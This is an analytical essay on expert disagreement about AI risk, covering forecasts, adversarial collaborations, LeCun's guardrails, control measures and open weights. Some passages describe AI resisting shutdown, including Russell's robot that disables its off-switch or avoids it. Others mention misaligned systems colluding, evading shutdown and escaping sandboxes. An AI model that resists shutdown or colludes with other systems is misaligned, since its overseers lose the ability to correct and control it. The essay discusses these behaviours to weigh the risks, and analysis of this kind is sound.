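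The two groups also differ in an unexpected way about future AI, though this doesn't affect their shared rule about critical systems, which is about today's AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, the more alarmed group, think it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still do the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

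They want openness about automated AI research for different reasons too. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect this research to cause an intelligence explosion, and disclosure would warn governments of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other outside limits to hold progress back, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In their view, disclosure would help even without an explosion. Openness is therefore the item on the list that the two groups are most likely to keep agreeing on, since neither has to change its forecast to support it.

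### The forecasts a year later

Most of the deadlines are still two or three years away, so a check in late 2026 can only be provisional.

| Forecast of November 2025 | Date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most existing benchmarks become too easy | The next few years, possibly 2027 or 2028 | Holding, and perhaps early |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks | End of 2029 | Too early to judge |
| AI cannot discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Strained |
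| Strong AGI has probably not arrived | Before 2029 | Holding so far |
| AI research speeds up, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | Strained |

The benchmark forecast has done best. Kapoor and colleagues thought AI might outscore the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3, a then-unfinished set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard supporting software, up from a best score of about 0.5% in March. The forecast has not yet been fully met, because it requires a single system to pass every capability benchmark in three companies' technical reports.

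The two groups disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about a model's ability to do useful work, so high scores don't settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could solve a standard set of programming problems better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree there is a gap but think it is smaller, and they treat some tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how close full automation is.

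The forecast about everyday tasks uses the example of booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but will not book London by mistake. Kapoor and colleagues thought AI might still make such errors in 2029 and then claim to have succeeded. The forecast is hard to refute because the two groups wrote that they would not be very surprised by such failures, which is compatible with the failures disappearing. Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra's performance uneven, but they tested specialist work, not everyday tasks.

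The essay's forecast about science has aged worst. The essay predicted that in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude casts doubt on this. The forecast survives on a strict reading, because Alpöge chose the approach and because a proof is arguably not a discovery about nature. Both defences depend on definitions that few people would have thought important a year earlier.

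Some evidence also challenges the expectation of a modest acceleration in AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. People may disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic, and this is one estimate for one company. It is also far below the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues examined.

No system yet fits the definition of strong AGI, so the forecast still holds. It was a much bolder statement for one group than for the other, because "probably not before 2029" might have meant a 60% chance to one and a 99% chance to the other. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since revised their model of these dates, first in December 2025, according to their research group, the AI Futures Project.

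### Eight weeks of structured argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, March 2024) describes an earlier attempt to measure such disagreements. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds, and it ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants.

Half of the participants were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and two were specialists. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject and whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the other group spent 31. They argued on a private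 forum, and every two weeks each talked to a member of the other group by video, usually with a moderator. In the calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for the cruxes of their disagreement.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

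| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' final ranges still did not overlap. Six concerned participants lowered their figures and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. The arguments may therefore have moved people even less than the medians suggest. In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement.

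### Why no single event would settle it

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes and tested 37 forecasting questions, all but one of them about events before 2030. Let U be the catastrophe and C an event that might occur first. A consistent forecaster's estimate has to satisfy:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U if C does not happen)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 20% and of C at 35%. If C happening would raise their estimate of the catastrophe to 28%, C not happening would have to lower it to about 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is 20. A good crux has to be reasonably likely and make a large difference to the estimate.

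The formula also shows why sceptics could not expect to change their estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, because if the chance were higher, their current estimate would have to be above 0.1%.

The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the group's median probability that the event would happen by 2030, followed by its median probability of the catastrophe if it did.

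| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, then 25% | 1%, then 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20%, then 6% | 3%, then 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, then 28% | 5%, then 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, then 2% | 5%, then 0.10% |
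| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10%, then 20% | 20%, then 0.12% |

The event in the first row was one of the best cruxes. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. But learning whether they had would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. For each group, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A shift among alignment researchers would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate.

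Alpöge's proof is early evidence on one of these questions, since the Riemann hypothesis was on the list. For the proof to count, experts had to judge that prompts to an AI had identified the key pieces of the solution, which seems likely but not certain. Sceptics had thought such a success twice as likely as the concerned group did. If the proof counts, it should hardly change either group's estimate, even though it is astonishing mathematics.

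These conditional forecasts are fragile. The organisers asked twice how likely a later catastrophe would be if AI caused two successive disasters, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour. The lower estimate would mean that the disasters made them less worried. The organisers could not tell how much such answers reflect a belief about the event itself and how much they reflect a guess about the kind of world in which it would happen.

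The groups' forecasts were closer when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and included other disasters, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

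The participants gave different dates because they trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory, and thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. At the 2025 workshop, opponents similarly could agree about the next few years but not about the century.

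Some sceptics took the risk seriously even though they thought it was low. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policy as a 25% chance. These were individual comments, and the project did not ask participants to agree on policies.

### Who agrees to take part

The organisers chose sceptics partly for their well-argued forecasts and willingness to collaborate. They found the concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The joint essay came from an even narrower group, a handful of people who had already debated each other several times. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations in a year.

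Opponents who write together can show that their outlooks are compatible on a given point. If Kokotajlo and Narayanan both support independent audits without giving up anything they believe, then people can support audits whether they expect short or long timelines. Only a survey can show how many researchers hold each outlook. The opponents who write together also don't speak for people who reject the conversation itself. LeCun dismisses the fear of extinction, and Gebru and her co-authors objected to setting the agenda around imagined superhuman minds, so they might all reject the first point of a text that begins with strong AGI.

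Scholars patient enough to work with their opponents may also differ from others in how readily they change their minds, but even they don't always do so. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of academics who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The small shift in beliefs in the AI project therefore doesn't prove that its participants were unusually stubborn.

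Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even the easy measures both sides accept will be a huge challenge to put into practice. Nobody in either group can order a company to admit auditors.

### Marcus and Hinton

Marcus and Hinton were less obvious partners, since by Marcus's account they were not known for getting along. In May 2023, just after Hinton left Google, Marcus set out their differences in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. Marcus wants AI to use symbols, explicit representations like those in algebra or logic, and Hinton rejects this approach. Hinton also thinks neural networks understand the world, which Marcus disputes. Marcus supposed, too, that Hinton expected AGI sooner than he did.

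Marcus nevertheless agreed with every worry Hinton had expressed to *The New York Times*: a flood of false images and text, misuse by people with bad intentions, and future systems that learn unexpected behaviour. Their technical dispute mainly affects the reason for the last worry. A network can do harm because it does not understand what it is doing, if Marcus is right, or because it understands well enough to pursue the wrong goal effectively, if Hinton is. Either way, developers need to test it before they rely on it.

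Their remedies were similar but not identical. Marcus proposed a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI, supported by governments, companies and researchers. Hinton wanted leading scientists to work together on controlling the technology, and thought companies should not scale it up further until they knew whether they could control it. Taken literally, Hinton's condition is stricter than Marcus's proposal and would reach at least level 3, though Marcus had signed the letter calling for a pause and Hinton had not.

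A few days later, Marcus published an exchange with Hinton in *AI risks, short-term and long*. He concluded that they now both saw serious risks, immediate and distant, and a need to involve independent scientists. Marcus wrote both articles while seeking supporters for his agency, so they are better evidence of how much common ground he saw than of what Hinton would have agreed to sign.

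## The argument for care, premise by premise

Marcus and Hinton could support similar precautions while disagreeing about how neural networks work, because the case for care depends on a few broad claims that people can accept for different reasons. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. AI more capable than people in most fields may arrive soon enough to plan for.
2. Nobody has a method that ensures such AI will do what people intend.
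3. A failure could be vast and irreversible.
4. Precautions taken beforehand cost less than the loss they avert.

If all four premises are true, AI development should proceed with care. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that a disaster is likely or that machines will be conscious or hostile. But the premises don't establish how much care to take, because an easy precaution may be justified when a more burdensome one isn't.

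### Soon enough to plan for

Hinton and Bengio argue for the first premise in the paper on intelligence explosions, where they and 20 co-authors say that AI may soon speed up its own development. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes trying a very small version of this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI model to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it completed every step after that single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that had trained it. Conitzer concludes mainly that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, not that it can come up with radically new ideas.

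LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually match people in every field, including science, in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. He disagrees about when this will happen. In March 2024 he expected it to take at least a decade and probably much more, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

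Narayanan and Kapoor question the comparison itself. They think intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They also expect people to remain hard to beat at some important tasks. In forecasting elections, for example, much of the error comes from chance, so trained teams may already be close to the best possible result. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform these teams at forecasting, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes their argument at length.

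The AI Futures Project agrees that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be but sees no reason to put that limit at the human level. Forecasting improved in the 1980s, when Philip Tetlock began to identify unusually good forecasters, and again around 2015 with better ways of combining forecasts. Before either improvement, it would have been wrong to call the existing record unbeatable. This history is a good reply to the claim that people are near the limit, but it doesn't show how far above them the limit is.

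The premise also depends less on the crisis being near than its critics sometimes assume. The AI Futures Project argues that some basic preparation could be worthwhile even if the crisis were 25 to 200 years away, and gives antibiotic resistance as an example of a problem that earlier generations could have reduced with little effort. LeCun has compared worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about turbojets too early. He has a point about detailed technical rules, which may not fit a design nobody has invented. But a government that hires technical experts or learns to investigate AI accidents can use those skills whatever the design.

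### Getting AI to do what people intend

Russell has long argued that nobody knows how to ensure that very capable AI does what people want. Conitzer quotes Russell's remark in *Human Compatible* that researchers are "only just beginning to get a handle on" analysing even the simplest real decision-making systems, let alone machines that can design their own successors. Conitzer is not sure they have made much progress since.

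In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. His working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI build its own successors. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

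Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people were imagining different futures. In one, AI becomes a much better hacker and mathematician but mostly stays on computers. In another, it controls factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. In the most extreme, it thinks in concepts people can't grasp, so asking for their approval would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Most people at the event were already worried about self-improving AI, so the exercise is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. Still, it suggests that people who agree there is a danger may have no shared idea of how to remove it.

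Some researchers hope that AI will do the alignment research. Conitzer would welcome its help but doubts that people can safely hand over the whole job. The AI given that job would be the last system that people themselves aligned, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what could go wrong.

LeCun agrees that today's language models are not controllable, though he has thought them too weak to be a threat, as *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes. He told Manyika that developers fine-tune models on common questions, but the training always misses some unusual ones, and a model can suddenly produce nonsense on these. He therefore wants a different kind of system. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) asked for AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

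His proposed system would use a world model to predict the result of each plan it considered, and would then choose the plan with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, the total cost is:

T + G

T measures how far the predicted result falls short of the task, and G is a penalty for breaking a guardrail, such as a rule against hurting people. The system would calculate the penalty every time it chose a plan. A language model has no such separate check, and its behavior depends on what it learned in training.

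This works only if developers can write the right penalties. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that his design could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem in the part that sets its basic costs, which works somewhat like pain or curiosity in people. For example, a rule against hurting people fails if the system doesn't recognise an outcome as harmful. LeCun concedes that the guardrails won't be simple and that no mathematical proof will guarantee safety. He doesn't claim to have the method that Russell says is missing, but expects developers to find good enough guardrails by trial and correction.

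### Does AI need a wish to dominate?

LeCun's best-known argument that AI won't cause human extinction is that a desire to dominate has to be "hardwired into an intelligent system", as he told the podcast host Lex Fridman. He said evolution gave this desire to social animals such as people, chimpanzees and wolves, but not to orangutans, which live mostly alone and are almost as smart as people. In his view, AI would not be a species competing with humanity, and its makers have good reasons to make it submissive. He has also pointed out that the smartest people don't dominate everyone else.

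Russell replies that an AI could resist people without any such desire. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it just sets off, its expected score is 0.95. If it first disables the switch, losing 0.01 points for the delay, its expected score is 0.99, so a robot that simply maximises its expected score will disable the switch.

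LeCun's guardrails can fix this case. A penalty of 0.1 points for disabling the switch lowers that plan's score to 0.89, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But it may then find a route where nobody can reach the switch. Taking that route also loses 0.01 points but carries no penalty. The developers can add a penalty for that too. Whether they can prevent every such plan depends on how many exist and whether they notice each one in time.

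So the dispute over dominance is partly a misunderstanding. LeCun is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a craving for status, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on one. People have driven orangutans towards extinction, for example, largely by clearing forests for farmland, without any wish to rule over them. LeCun calls it preposterous to think that AI would eliminate people out of indifference, because its makers would build it to serve them, but that again relies on the guardrails working.

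### One rogue system among many

LeCun also has an argument that would hold even if some guardrails failed. He expects developers to start with systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot and improve them gradually, rather than switch on a superintelligence in a single moment. He thinks many groups will do this at the same time, because news of a breakthrough spreads quickly and rivals soon reproduce it. Some of their systems will be safe, and people can use these against any that go rogue. If a hostile government built an AI to manipulate voters, for instance, its messages would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would block them like spam.

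This is a serious reason to doubt that one faulty system could overpower everyone, but it depends on the systems failing independently. Suppose that five developers each build a system with a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five go wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If there is also a 5% chance that all five share a method with a hidden fault that makes them dangerously misaligned, the chance rises to at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

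The AI Futures Project worries that attackers' and defenders' AIs could both be misaligned. Its members argue that there would then be no defence, and the systems might even make a deal with each other. They accept that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned, so the disagreement is about how hard alignment is and how similar the systems will be.

Defence can also be harder than attack, as in Chan and colleagues' example of viruses and vaccines. LeCun told Fridman that the language models of early 2024 gave would-be makers of biological weapons no real advantage over a search engine and a library, and that the laboratory work was much harder than following written instructions. Laboratory work is still a real obstacle, but his comparison with a search engine may not hold for much stronger models.

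### Safety as engineering

LeCun likes to compare AI to the turbojet, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of adjustments, without first finding a general principle of jet-engine safety. He says manufacturers don't have a separate group for turbojet safety, because a better engine is a safer one. He likewise expects better AI to be safer because it will be more useful and controllable. He dismisses the idea that a slight mistake in a guardrail would kill everyone.

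Trial and correction work when people notice a failure, survive it and can still change the design. An engine failure on a test stand meets these conditions. So did the AI failures of the past two years, including several kinds that Conitzer thinks nobody had clearly anticipated. LeCun's supporters can take this as evidence that developers are learning from small mistakes. A critic can reply that people corrected these systems because the systems were too weak to stop them, so the corrections aren't evidence that people could shut down a model strong enough to try to evade shutdown.

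Gradual progress would reduce this problem but wouldn't remove it. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, engineers are more likely to see a warning before a disaster. But if AI research speeds up as sharply as Chan and colleagues think possible, engineers could face several new generations in the time they now need to understand one.

The turbojet comparison also supports more regulation than LeCun tends to emphasise. Aviation authorities test and certify new types of engine before airlines can use them, which is level 3 on the scale of care. In JoongAng Ilbo's 2023 Korean interview *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*, LeCun said that consumer products need regulation but the technology doesn't. So he could support a safety test for an AI product on sale but oppose one that a company had to pass before training a model. Regulating only products is not enough if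 a model can do serious harm during internal testing, before it becomes a product.

### Control without full alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason not to wait for a solution to alignment. In a passage quoted on the blog ayjay, they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They think people can keep this control by limiting what AI systems may do and checking their behavior, even if the systems' goals are imperfect.

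Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. A model that writes a polite email about an overdue payment usually can't tell whether the request comes from the real company. It could judge better if it knew a lot about the user, but collecting that information would create new privacy and security risks. They therefore put most of the defence outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They support alignment for reducing harmful outputs and deterring casual criminals, but don't expect it to stop determined ones.

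To prevent accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits before release and at intervals afterwards. Software can monitor a system while it works and call in a person when its behaviour changes. Developers can also follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misreads instructions should fail early and do little damage. Some failures will still be surprises, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected events.

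The AI Futures Project expects such controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people, and values them mainly because they give people more time before then. A mediocre control system does this in the project's own scenario. The project's members compare the problem to espionage. A good password stops most criminals, but no computer system can fully protect an intelligence agency from a trusted spy, so the agency also has to know that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. The project's members think people will likewise need to know what superhuman AI is trying to do.

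They also doubt that organisations will be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and produced violent abuse for hours. Its owners took it offline briefly, and millions of people went on using it afterwards. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by a hospital, even though hospitals had been slow to adopt specialised AI tools.

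These examples weaken the claim that caution will automatically limit the use of AI. They don't show that control can't work, since a company could have tested Grok's update properly. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits both accounts, because a better sandbox might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI had not built one. Whichever group is right about later systems, both have reason to want better controls now. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents" and lists mandatory incident reports among the measures both groups support.

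### What care costs

The most direct drawback of care is that it delays useful products. LeCun told Manyika that cars with automatic emergency braking, which uses a type of neural network he helped to develop, have 40% fewer frontal collisions. By that figure, delaying the system would lead to more collisions. But emergency braking doesn't need a frontier model, so a well-drafted moratorium on frontier models wouldn't delay it. To estimate the losses from a moratorium, people have to ask which benefits only the most powerful general models can provide.

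Delay could also slow safety work. In the JoongAng Ilbo interview, LeCun argued that researchers have to develop AI further to find out how to make it safer, so holding them back would only make matters worse. His argument is plausible for faults that appear only in stronger models, but less convincing for faults researchers can already study, such as a leaky sandbox.

Some precautions have the drawback of requiring secrecy, especially those that keep research away from criminals and rival countries. LeCun says that publication lets other scientists find mistakes that a company's own staff miss. In Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), he argues that rivals would still get the research, "just with a delay", while the country that restricted it would lose the benefit of other people's improvements. But he told Manyika that one could set a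 higher threshold for publishing work close to a finished product, for reasons of safety or geopolitics, although this would slow the country's progress. So he objects mainly to secrecy in basic research.

Concentration of power worries Yann LeCun most. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that he is more concerned about regulatory capture than about extinction. Regulatory capture means that dominant companies shape rules in ways that keep out smaller competitors. A large laboratory can hire fifty people to deal with auditors, while a start-up with ten employees can't. Even a reasonable rule can have this effect if it costs every company the same amount.

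### The case for open weights

LeCun expects AI assistants to supply nearly all the information people get from the digital world, according to a transcript of his speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). Every assistant has biases, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled them all, those companies could shape the opinions and culture of everyone else. He thinks people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a choice of newspapers. Few countries can afford to train a leading model, but many could adapt one whose weights anyone can download.

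He is helping to organise Project Tapestry, which aims to build such a model jointly. Each participant would train on its own data and computers, then send the others its updated model parameters instead of the data. Repeating this would produce a shared model that each participant could adapt to its own language and values. This could reduce a few companies' control over AI. However, because everyone would start from the same base, a hidden fault in it could spread to all the adapted versions. That would weaken the basis for LeCun's hope that safe systems will defend people against rogue ones.

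LeCun considers the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compares limits on access to restrictions on the printing press. He said at the VivaTech fair in Paris, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie. The printing press comparison fits a model that answers questions, but it fits an agent less well. Someone who learns lock-picking from a book still has to break into the house, whereas an agent with the right tools could carry out a computer break-in itself.

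According to NDTV's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that open weights encourage research and competition and let people run models on their own computers. But users can remove the safeguards more easily, authorities have more trouble tracing misuse, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. LeCun told Fridman that open models should have basic guardrails that everyone can agree on. In his proposed design, a person with full access to the system could presumably delete the guardrail penalties from the calculation.

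The same report found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. LeCun can use this to argue that secrecy achieves little. Supporters of restrictions can answer that even a few months are valuable if banks and hospitals use them to fix weaknesses that a new model can exploit.

The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It would focus regulation on the leading companies, because its members expect them to reach dangerous capabilities first. Such rules could even help open models compete. This approach answers LeCun's fear of rules that protect the largest companies, but only while the most capable models stay closed. If an open model took the lead, regulators would have to choose between keeping access open and controlling the model.

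### A break-even probability

Comparing expected gains with costs also shows how likely a disaster must be before a precaution is worthwhile. A measure that costs C and removes a share e of the probability p of a loss L pays if:

p > C / (e × L)

The numbers in the table are invented and serve only as an illustration. They set L at 100 units.

| Measure | Level of care | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (e) | Pays if p is above |
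|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing regime | 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| Licence before release | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Long moratorium | 4 or 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |

In the 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic ended with a 0.12% probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant with 20%. With the costs in the table, both should support the testing regime, because it costs 0.01 units and would save an expected 0.024 units by the sceptic's estimate and 4 units by the concerned participant's. The sceptic should oppose the licence and the moratorium, while the concerned participant should support both. Someone who put the probability at 5% should support the licence but not the moratorium.

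People who disagree about the danger can therefore still support the same milder precautions, but their agreement can end abruptly as the measures become more demanding. Earlier precautions also make later ones less valuable. If the testing has already removed 20% of the risk, the moratorium can only reduce what is left, so the initial risk needed to justify it rises from 10% to 12.5%.

### How far to trust the calculation

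Nobody knows the value of e for any of these measures. If the tests missed most dangerous behaviour and removed only 1% of the risk instead of 20%, the threshold for testing would rise from 0.05% to 1%, and the median sceptic should no longer support testing. A moratorium that removed only 5% would be justified only if disaster were certain. Its effect would depend on whether other countries joined and whether researchers used the time well. If LeCun is right that delay holds back safety research, e could be negative, and no value of p would justify a moratorium.

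Precautions can also create new dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few organizations might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, while wide access would have the opposite effects. If the moratorium added a 4% chance of a lasting concentration of power, with a loss of 50 units, its expected cost would rise by 2 units and its threshold from 10% to 14%. Measures with a low expected cost are much more sensitive to such side effects. If the testing regime added just a 0.1% chance of the same outcome, its expected cost would rise from 0.01 to 0.06 units and its threshold from 0.05% to 0.3%. The median sceptic would then have a good reason to oppose it. The regulatory capture that worries LeCun could therefore threaten even the agreement on testing, unless the rules keep the burden on small companies low.

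The size of the loss matters even more. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future centuries could set L at 100,000 units instead of 100. The moratorium would then be worthwhile at any p above 0.01%, and even the median sceptic should support it. But a bad moratorium could also harm future generations, for example by helping a dictatorship to last, so the estimate of its downsides would have to rise as well. The result then depends mostly on guesses about the distant future.

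Narayanan and Kapoor reject this use of probabilities altogether. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no record of similar events or exact model for AI catastrophe, so they regard the published figures as personal judgments. They class catastrophic misalignment, unlike nuclear war, as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

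The AI Futures Project replies that people who are very unsure whether something is safe shouldn't act as if it were. It says that forecasts of nuclear war are also uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, yet governments still prepare for it. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to act on because it hadn't happened yet. It admits that other scares came to nothing.

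Disagreement among experts doesn't settle the matter either. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this disagreement as a sign of an immature field. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, concede that immature technologies are usually too weak to be dangerous. They argue that AI is different because companies can make it more powerful without understanding how it works. That lack of understanding is a reason to distrust very confident estimates of p, including very high ones.

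The break-even formula avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require an exact probability. To support the testing regime in the table, a person only has to think the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,000. Even someone who distrusts every published estimate might accept that. Fewer people could say with the same confidence that the chance is above 1 in 10, the threshold for the moratorium.

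Narayanan and Kapoor also have an objection that doesn't depend on p. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they don't know how to quantify the harm of breaking this principle. The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against biased AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor want, would meet the same standard. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle applies most easily to a ban. It is a much weaker objection to funding safety research or teaching officials how AI works, since neither takes away anyone's freedom to build AI.

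## When advanced AI will arrive: forecasts and how they fared

The case for care assumes that very capable AI may arrive soon enough to plan for. In 2026, forecasters gave dates from 2027 to 2050, though often for different events. Forecasters have also erred in both directions. Experts underestimated how well AI would do on some tests, while some of the best-known forecasts of rapid change were pushed back in 2025 and then brought sharply forward in November 2026.

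### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the narrowest event, the arrival of an "automated coder". An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The system could still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same group's November forecast, focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with this system would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also forecasts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

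Having such a system is different from letting it run the company's research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, define "handoff" as complete when no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises AI research. A company could own a superhuman AI researcher for years and never reach this point, because its managers insisted on approving each large training run. Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect a complete handoff between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's own target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

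The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the article sets a higher standard, top human performance.

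Other forecasts estimate when AI could become dangerous. According to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, Hinton said in November that he warns audiences AI could become more intelligent than people within ten years. He had just heard lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. Christiano thought the risk of losing control of AI within three years was high, and saw a real risk of it within six to twelve months. Hinton found this terrifying and began to consider earlier dates himself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that people could pass a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, well before AI was visibly in charge.

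| Event | Date or probability | Condition or qualification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks of eight or more expert hours, 80% of the time | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028 | Group medians | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's median in April | AI Futures Project |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target, not a probability | The Indian Express |
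| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under | Mowshowitz's own judgement | Mowshowitz |
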